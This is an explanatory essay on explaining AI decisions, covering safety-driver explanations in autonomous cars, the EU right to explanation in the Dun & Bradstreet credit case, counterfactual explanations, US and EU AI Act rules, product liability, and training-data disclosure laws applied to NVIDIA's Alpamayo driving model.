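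In the other case the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system was stopping the car. After noticing this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

In both cases the driver had already invented a plausible but wrong explanation. People do this whether or not the car explains itself, which is a good reason to give safety drivers accurate information. The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using real driving scenes from Las Vegas, and found that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Tomov puts the loss in driving performance at less than 1%.

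These prediction tests are better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because a prediction can be right or wrong. But they used an early experimental planner with notable gaps, and an explanation can reveal much more about such a planner than about one that rarely fails. Predicting a mistake is also easier than preventing it. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) points out that nobody has yet shown that people gain the insight early enough to intervene reliably.

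### Two seconds to act

Suppose the safety driver has two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 27 metres. One of the explanations in the Oxford simulator was "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, those seven words take 2.8 seconds to say. The driver would run out of time before the sentence ended, and would still have to look up, decide whether to believe it and reach the brake.

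A screen conveys information faster than a voice, but it takes the driver's eyes off the road. If the Uber operator in Tempe had been watching a display of the software's labels, she would have seen them keep changing, when she needed an alarm that made her look up. The NTSB's investigators could make sense of the changes because they had months to replay them, compare them with the design rules, and discard explanations that turned out to be wrong.

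In an emergency, a driver needs a signal to look or to brake, and the reasons are more useful beforehand. In the cyclist case, the driver learned something from one stop and used it at the next. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which drivers trained to use an automated system reacted faster in emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than untrained drivers. Briefly telling drivers in advance that the current software does not respond reliably to cyclists would probably help more than a perfect explanation in the last two seconds.

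### When explanations do help

Explanations work best when the reader can check them against something else. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with an AI system's help and could compare its explanations with the evidence. Some reported spotting errors in the system's logic this way. Similarly, a passenger can check "Braking for a pedestrian on the right" by looking to the right, but has no such way to check a statement that the software put the risk of collision at 60%.

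People who can check may not do it well. The participants said they used the explanations in 55.5% of cases when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong, a small difference. Chanda's physicians could see the sources and were still misled by some of them.

Checking also takes time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance partly to time pressure. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study in which people often accepted even wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. A hospital can create that pause by asking for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the AI's, but there is no time for one when a car is about to hit something.

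Expertise helps because experts have an independent answer to compare with. Experts can also learn from an explanation they receive before a task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts received an explanation of an AI's overall logic before a series of prediction tasks. The experts became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively.

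An engineer reviewing yesterday's hard stops knows the software and has an afternoon to check each explanation against a recording. A passenger usually has none of these advantages and can check an explanation only against the view out of the window.

### How to test an explanation on its users

A developer can find out whether an explanation helps with an experiment like the following.

1. **Define the user, the decision and the time limit.** Recruit people like those who will use the explanation, and test them at the speed at which they will have to act. *What and When to Explain?* recommends real driving conditions where possible, and its researchers compared types and timings of explanation on the road.
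2. **Randomly assign people to no AI, AI alone, or AI with the explanation.** The middle group is essential, because without it the explanation gets credit for the advice. A fourth group could get a fluent but empty explanation, since Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had effects similar to real ones.
3. **Include plenty of trials in which the system is wrong.** Some of the wrong answers should come with convincing explanations. Other trials should pair a correct action with a wrong explanation, as the Oxford drives did. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, likewise studied explanation errors with 232 people in a simulated driving study, along with how harmful and difficult the situation seemed.
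4. **Record what people would do before and after they see the advice.** For a driver, pause the scene and ask what the car will do next, then run separate trials at full speed and record when the driver brakes. Don't rely on asking people whether the explanation influenced them. In a radiography study cited by *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, the format of explanations affected radiologists largely without their noticing.
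5. **Report the four outcomes separately,** with adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice as two numbers. For drivers, add missed takeovers and unnecessary ones, because a driver who brakes at every message will never miss a hazard but may well get hit from behind.
6. **Set the pass mark and the sample size in advance.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 65% to 50%, a trial needs about 170 relevant decisions in each group, and more if each person makes several. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda's study were of this kind, where the physician was right and the AI wrong. At that rate each group would have to make about 2,600 decisions, so it is cheaper to add wrong answers on purpose and spread them over many participants, so that nobody sees enough of them to become suspicious.

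## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Researchers provide explanations to participants in their experiments, but a company may choose not to explain a decision, and the person affected then needs a legal right to demand an explanation. The leading European case on that right is about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian phone operator refused a phone contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had rated her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

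The company had told her very little. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which hardly explained why the operator thought she might not pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The company told CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought she already had enough information. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose:

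- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these answers. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much of this the law required.

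### What the Court required

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

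Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. That phrase appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory paragraph. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Selbst and Powles's opposing argument that the rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

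In February 2025 the Court reached a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. It held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, because nobody can contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data the company used. If the real assessment of CK differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company must explain that difference too.

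The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Suppose the company had sent CK an equation with 40 coded variables. Even if the equation accurately described the calculation, she would not know whether her address or her age had counted against her. The company also cannot use complexity as an excuse for not explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

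Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the operator had refused the contract. But the Court had already held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

If a company considers information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to pass on to the person. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may still be limited in how far she can check the company's account herself, but an independent body can check it for her.

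Two weeks later the Austrian authority warned the credit industry's trade association in a letter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough. Companies must address the individual case in their answers and can be fined if they don't.

### Finding the smallest change

The Court's suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. Their example is a refused applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. They saw this as a way to help people without revealing or simplifying the model. To find such a statement, software searches for a changed version of the applicant, x′, that solves:

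min over x′, max over λ of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the lender's model, and y′ is the score needed for approval. The first term is a penalty for missing that score. The second, d, measures how much the applicant would have to change:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The sum runs over the applicant's features. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much.

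Take an invented lender with a simple model:

score = income in £1,000s + 2 × savings in £1,000s + 3 × years at current address − 7.5 × missed payments

An applicant earns £30,000, has saved £2,000, has lived at her address for one year, and has two missed payments on her record. Her score is 30 + 4 + 3 − 15 = 22, and the lender requires 37. Suppose the MADs are £10,000 for income, £3,000 for savings, four years for time at the address, and one for the number of missed payments.

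The weight λ controls how heavily the software penalises a score that misses 37. At λ = 0.001, the penalty for leaving her details unchanged is only 0.001 × 15² = 0.225, less than the penalty for any change that would get her the loan, so the software changes nothing. At λ = 0.1 the best solution falls about 0.4 points short of 37, and at λ = 10 it falls 0.004 short. In practice the software raises λ step by step until the score is close enough.

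### Five true answers

Each of these changes would bring the applicant's score to exactly 37.

| What would have to be different | Distance | Use to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Six years at her address, not one | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 | None for the next five years |
| Income of £45,000, not £30,000 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.50 | Little, unless she finds a much better job |
| No missed payments, not two | 2 ÷ 1 = 2.00 | Decisive if the record is wrong |
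| Income of £35,000 and savings of £7,000 | 0.50 + 1.67 = 2.17 | A realistic plan |
| Savings of £9,500, not £2,000 | 7.5 ÷ 3 = 2.50 | A realistic plan, but slower |

The formula selects the first row because it has the smallest distance, but that row is no use to someone who needs a loan this year. If the missed payments belong to another person with the same name, she needs the third row, because it gives her grounds to contest the refusal. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals.

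Counterfactuals have an advantage over feature attribution because each one reports the result of changing an input to the lender's own model. The statement is true if the lender ran this test honestly, but the lender also chooses which true statements to send. For example, a lender that doesn't want to discuss its records could tell every applicant to earn more.

The choice of distance also affects which counterfactuals are found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict American law students' first-year grades. When the distance ignored the different scales of the features, one counterfactual gave a student an impossible earlier grade average of 8.4. Dividing by the MAD removed this problem and produced counterfactuals that left most features unchanged. For two black students, these counterfactuals changed both the entrance exam score and the student's race, which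 showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### Advice that expires before anyone can follow it

Applicants usually treat a counterfactual as advice, but it may be bad advice even when it is true. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account. She raises her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year, and applies again at 34 with the full $14,000.

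The bank's statement covered a 32-year-old earning $50,000 with exactly $14,000. She now differs from that person in age and income, and a complicated model might refuse her for either reason. It might even refuse someone with $15,000. Günther and colleagues prove that people learn essentially nothing about the model's behaviour from a counterfactual unless it holds over some region around the applicant or around the suggested change.

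They propose that lenders attach a card stating where the advice holds. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card states that a refused applicant should open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or number of dependants could alter the result. The idea is sensible, and it would also expose lenders whose models behave strangely, because their cards would have to state that the advice covers almost nobody. An applicant saving for two years would probably also want the lender to commit to using the same model, which the card does not require.

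### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit applicants have had a right to reasons for a refusal since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

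This right is broader than the European one in one respect, because it covers decisions made by people as well as machines, but it gives the applicant less information. A lender refusing the applicant in the table could write "length of residence" and "delinquent past credit obligations", without saying how these counted or what would have changed the result. If the lender uses a complex model, it also has to work out which reasons were the principal ones. Lenders often use feature attribution for this, although Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings with that method.

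The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that the duty still applies when a lender uses a complex algorithm. According to a law firm's reading on JD Supra, lenders have to understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, even if they bought the model from another company. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders can't pick reasons from the regulator's sample form if those aren't the real reasons.

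Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, reports the withdrawal of multiple guidance items on credit refusals by AI. The Act and Regulation B still apply, so a lender that sends false reasons is breaking the law. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that state enforcement and private lawsuits also continue. Lenders now have less official guidance on complex models and probably less reason to expect a federal investigation.

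### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since added explanation duties in its AI Act, which places the heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, employment or education, or if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 13 protects the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. A lender could use Article 13 to get instructions from the company that built its scoring model, but an applicant could not.

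Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system if they consider that the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers cases where a human makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment it adds little for fully automated refusals.

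In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU AI Act's main high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date. But Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the Act's *Article 113*, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026.

Probably no one can use this right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption covers the whole Act, so a lender could keep an old scoring model and not have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by August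 2030.

| Right | Who can use it | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person whose data the company used | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Decisions using most Annex III systems | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
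| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The credit applicant | Credit refusals by people or machines | 1970s |

European borrowers have a separate right to an explanation under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The right covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the GDPR's similar wording is an important guide to what lenders must explain under the directive.

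### Why a pedestrian is outside these rules

The AI Act leaves most of the regulation of driving systems to vehicle law. The Act applies in full, or nearly so, to products under the laws listed in Section A of its Annex I, such as medical devices. Motor vehicles are in Section B, along with aircraft, trains and ships, and in 2026 the EU moved machinery there too.

A driving system can count as high-risk under Section B, but Articles 13 and 86 still do not apply to it. Under Article 2(2) as amended, Section B products are subject only to the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, some closing provisions and conditional rules on supervised test schemes. The closing provisions require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including transparency, into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. Those requirements may therefore eventually apply to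 cars through the separate process of vehicle approval.

Even full coverage would not help a pedestrian much. Article 13 would give information to the robotaxi operator, and Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III. The only road traffic systems listed there are safety components used to manage traffic, such as software that controls traffic lights, and Article 86 excludes them.

She may have a claim under the GDPR, because the Court has interpreted "decision" broadly and being run over is certainly a significant effect. But the company would argue that its car was detecting obstacles and choosing a path, not making a decision about her as an individual. If she won that argument, she would gain a right to contest the car's movement, but only after it had injured her. The ordinary right to a copy of her personal data may be more useful, because it could cover camera footage in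 which she is identifiable, subject to the rights of other people in the footage.

The GDPR could still matter after the crash. If an insurer's software rejected her claim without human involvement, the decision would look much more like the refusal of CK's contract, and she could ask for the reasons.

### What the injured person has instead

Many injured pedestrians never need an explanation, because the vehicle's compulsory insurance pays. In Germany, for example, the vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries even when not at fault. The cause of the crash becomes important if the insurer then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer.

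A person can also sue the manufacturer directly under product liability law. The EU's 1985 directive doesn't require her to prove that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. When the product is a driving network, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence of a defect.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, changes this for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. If a car of this kind hit a woman crossing the road at night, her case could go as follows.

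1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a police report and a bystander's video.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the sensor recording, the software version and its test results. The order has to be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
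3. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage.
4. If the company cooperates but the technology is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.
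5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

According to the directive's recitals, she need not explain how an AI system works to show that the difficulty is excessive. This is a sensible way to handle an opaque network. If the log shows that the car never slowed but nobody can find out why, the lack of an explanation can hurt the company's case as well as hers. A developer that records readable labels and predictions would find it easier to rebut the presumption, so the directive gives companies a financial reason to build systems they can explain.

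Winning is still not easy. "Likely" has no numerical definition, and national courts may set different thresholds. She would probably need an expert to show, for instance, that the car stops in nine out of ten replays of the crash with the previous software release but in only two with the current one. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose and compile evidence, but their power to order new replays is less clear. In many countries, the company can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. The 1985 rules still apply to cars already on the market.

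American courts can compel a company to hand over similar records before trial. Injured people there generally have to prove the defect, although a jury can sometimes infer one from an obvious malfunction.

### Accountability or paperwork

Critics have long doubted that a right to explanation gives people any power over decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale with the central objection that an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions but barely describes it. Article 22 doesn't specify what a reviewer has to consider or when the decision must change. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that many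 automated decisions fall outside the rules.

Austrian cases since the judgment give the critics some support. In April 2021 a man asked a credit agency for an explanation. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score, and its systems could automatically refuse payment by instalments if a score was bad. A lower court decided that this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, annulled that ruling because nobody had established that an actual decision about him had relied on the score. Limiting the right to actual decisions is a fair reading of the GDPR, but people may then have to prove that a score counted against them before they can find out how it worked.

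Another person, who complained in 2018, got a better result but waited more than six years for it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific scores for this person. The court case revealed that the agency had sent scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018. In May 2025 the court rejected the agency's trade secrecy claim, because the agency had not identified any actual secrets, and gave it four weeks to explain its scoring.

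The legal right provided some accountability here by exposing a false answer. According to an Austrian decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), a company violated a person's rights by failing to explain an automated "RiskIndicator" and also by calculating it and passing it on. A finding against the practice itself can stop it, while a finding about information alone may only lead the company to write a better explanation.

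These cases all involve people willing to spend years in litigation, so they are weak evidence about what happens to everyone else. Most people refused a €10 phone contract will try another operator. The right seems to work best when an authority or a court can inspect the model, and when the company faces consequences for a bad explanation. The Product Liability Directive builds in such a consequence, because a company that withholds evidence faces a presumption against it, but under the GDPR the person usually has to persuade an authority to act first.

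Regulators could measure how much the right helps ordinary applicants by making lenders report how many people ask for an explanation, how many then contest the decision, and how many get a different result. If a lender sent 10,000 explanations and changed three decisions, either its model would be remarkably accurate or its explanations would be of little use. Regulators could find out which by checking a random sample of the refusals against the applicants' real records.

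## Disclosing training data: the European template and the California law

The right to an explanation covers what a company did with one person's data, but not the data a developer used to train the model. Two newer laws require developers to publish some information about training data. Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI. Legislators had chatbots and image generators in mind, so both laws fit a driving model rather badly.

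### Who asks about training data

After the driverless taxi's hard stop at night, a safety engineer would mostly want to know how many hours of night driving the training data contained, how many pedestrians were in it, and how many of them crossed outside a crosswalk. She would care much less about who owned the recordings.

An injured pedestrian wants to know whether the developer had reason to expect the failure. If the developer had only three training clips of people pushing bicycles across a dark road and released the software anyway, that is evidence about how careful it was. She needs the answer for one kind of scene and one software release, in a form a court will accept.

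Rights holders need to know whether the data included their own works. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me". A total number of images or articles would be useless to these plaintiffs because it wouldn't identify their works, but the safety engineer would have no use for a list of magazine issues.

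Regulators need answers that they can verify and compare across companies, and they need new ones whenever a developer retrains the model.

### The European template

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each type of data, the developer ticks one of three size bands. For video, the bands are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and over 1 million hours. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could use ten thousand times as much text without changing its answer.

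The form also calls for the latest collection date, the languages covered and, where relevant and readily available, regional or demographic features of the data. It then covers the sources one by one.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up over 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its type |
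| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages | Crawlers used, how they behave, collection dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users | Whether the developer trained on people's use of its products, and which products |
| AI-generated data | Which models generated it |
| Anything else | A description in the developer's own words |

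Finally, the developer describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission chose these levels of detail mainly to help people enforce their legal rights without exposing trade secrets. For licensed data, developers do little more than tick a box, because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about it. That is reasonable for copyright, but a pedestrian has no such contract from which to learn what data a developer used. The form does not ask for the exact mix of sources or for individual works. The owner of a website outside the top 10% can ask whether the developer used the site, but the developer does not have to answer.

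The duty began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. The notice set August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

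### California's twelve items

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that developers have released to Californians since 2022, whether free or paid. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items that it must include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
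- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of labels or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
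- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Some of the information California requires would interest a safety engineer more than the European form does. For example, she would learn from the types of labels whether the developer distinguished children from adults. California also counts testing and validation as part of training, so the summary has to cover the data the developer used to check the system.

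It is unclear how much detail the state can demand. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, points out that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. According to ECJ, another law firm, an earlier draft required a description of each dataset. ECJ asks whether a list of owners would now be enough, without matching owners to datasets. If so, a driving company could list only "our own vehicles."

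### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts usually treat more leniently than other compelled speech, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

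In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's law while the case continues. PPC Land reports that the judge let xAI sue because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But in the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

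The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to temporarily suspend the law, so xAI's constitutional claims would remain undecided even if it lost the appeal. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

The California law doesn't define "high-level", so it gives companies little guidance. But the same vagueness weakens xAI's trade-secret argument. If a company can comply by writing a few general paragraphs, it will struggle to show that the law forces it to disclose anything valuable.

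Supporters of the law want developers to disclose more than a few paragraphs. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues in a brief summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that accurate information about AI products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the advocacy group CAIDP argues on safety grounds that removing certain data is probably the best way to stop a model from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. AB 2013 would help only a little, since it requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned the data but gives nobody a way to verify the answer.

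### What developers have published

Developers' disclosures in California have been brief. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents when the law took effect, and expects other companies to follow their approach. OpenAI's document is a short summary that covers its systems together. Popular AI reports that the summary groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's disclosure also uses broad groups, such as public internet data. An illustrator could not learn from either disclosure whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

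Under the European rules, a developer that trains on public data must disclose much more than one that trains on private data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, filled in the template for SmolLM3, a small language model trained on public datasets, and could link to its main sources. A developer with the same amount of licensed data would not have to name any of it.

### NVIDIA's answers for a driving model

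NVIDIA has disclosed a good deal about Alpamayo-R1, the model that writes a reason and then plans a path. The data sheet, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), is titled with the model's newer name. It is ordinary product documentation, but its size bands match those on the European form. The table compares the data sheet's disclosures with what the two laws would require if they applied.

| Question | European template | AB 2013 | NVIDIA's answer |
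|---|---|---|---|
| How much data? | A size band | A number or range | 80,000 hours of driving, over 1 billion images, 700,000 written reasons |
| Where from? | Depends on the type of source | Sources or owners | NVIDIA's own recordings and the datasets behind its Cosmos-Reason model |
| Who or what labelled it? | Not required | Types of labels only | People, AI models and vehicle sensors |
| When was it collected? | Latest date, plus dates for web data | Period of collection | Not stated |
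| Is any of it AI-generated? | Yes or no, with the models' names | Yes or no | Yes, some of the reasons |
| How much was at night or in rain? | Not required | Not required | Not stated |
| How many pedestrians, and of what ages? | Only demographic features that are readily available | Not required | Not stated |

NVIDIA could answer every legal question in this table without telling a safety assessor how often the training data showed a person crossing a dark road. The data sheet mentions pedestrians and bad weather only as part of the test data, and it gives no numbers for them.

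The research paper, *Alpamayo-R1*, is more useful to an assessor because it describes how NVIDIA chose clips for labelling. The company kept clips with a clear driving decision and filtered out those that showed little about cause and effect. Its fixed list of decisions includes stopping for a red light, a stop line or a school bus, so an assessor could ask how many of the 700,000 reasons involve a school bus. NVIDIA could probably find the number with a search, but neither law requires it to.

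Even the basic figures are not entirely consistent. NVIDIA (2026), an overview of the model family, gives 3 million reasons for both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's data sheet for Alpamayo 1.5 also gives 3 million, so the overview may have merged the two models. An investigator would still need to establish which figure applies to the software that was driving.

The training recordings are private. NVIDIA offers a separate public dataset of 1,700 hours from 25 countries, about 2% the size of the private one. People can inspect the public dataset, but they cannot assume it has the same mix of scenes as the private one.

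### Whether either law covers a car

Article 53 probably does not cover Alpamayo. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. They exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and a driving model arguably fits that description. The underlying Cosmos-Reason model is more likely to count as general-purpose, because NVIDIA also trained it on material about robotics, healthcare, retail and logistics. If Alpamayo counted as a modified version of such a model, NVIDIA would have to describe only the data it added. Most of that is its own driving footage, which seems to belong under "anything else", the least structured part of the form.

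California's broader definition covers AI that can generate synthetic content "such as text, images, video, and audio" resembling its training data. Alpamayo generates text, so it fits fairly well, and anyone in California can request the weights. An end-to-end model that outputs only a path is harder to classify, because the path imitates recorded human paths but few people would call it content.

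AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and it does not mention cars. A lawyer could reasonably argue that legislators would not have exempted aircraft unless the law could otherwise cover vehicle-control systems, but no court has ruled on this argument.

The car would probably run a different model. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as a teacher model that runs in data centres, and a carmaker would use its outputs to train a smaller student model for the vehicle. If Article 53 applied to the student, the carmaker would have to name Alpamayo as a source of synthetic data. To trace the student's training data, the assessor would have to look up the documentation for Alpamayo and then for Cosmos-Reason.

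### Data rules written for safety

Article 10 of the AI Act, which is designed for safety, requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The developer must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health or safety, and must consider the place and setting where people will use the system. These requirements would suit a driving model much better than those of Article 53. However, Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, for the same reason that Article 13 doesn't, and the developer records the information in technical documentation for the authorities, not on a public website.

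The car industry's own standards are more detailed. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, developers following ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 should find what a driving dataset lacks, show that it is complete and representative, and trace each data requirement to the hazard behind it. Suppose engineers find that low sun hides pedestrians from the camera. They might require 2,000 clips of pedestrians in low sun, count how many they have, collect the rest, and record a test result for that condition. If the car later hits someone at sunset, an investigator can see whether the company knew about the hazard, whether it collected the clips, and whether the test was too easy.

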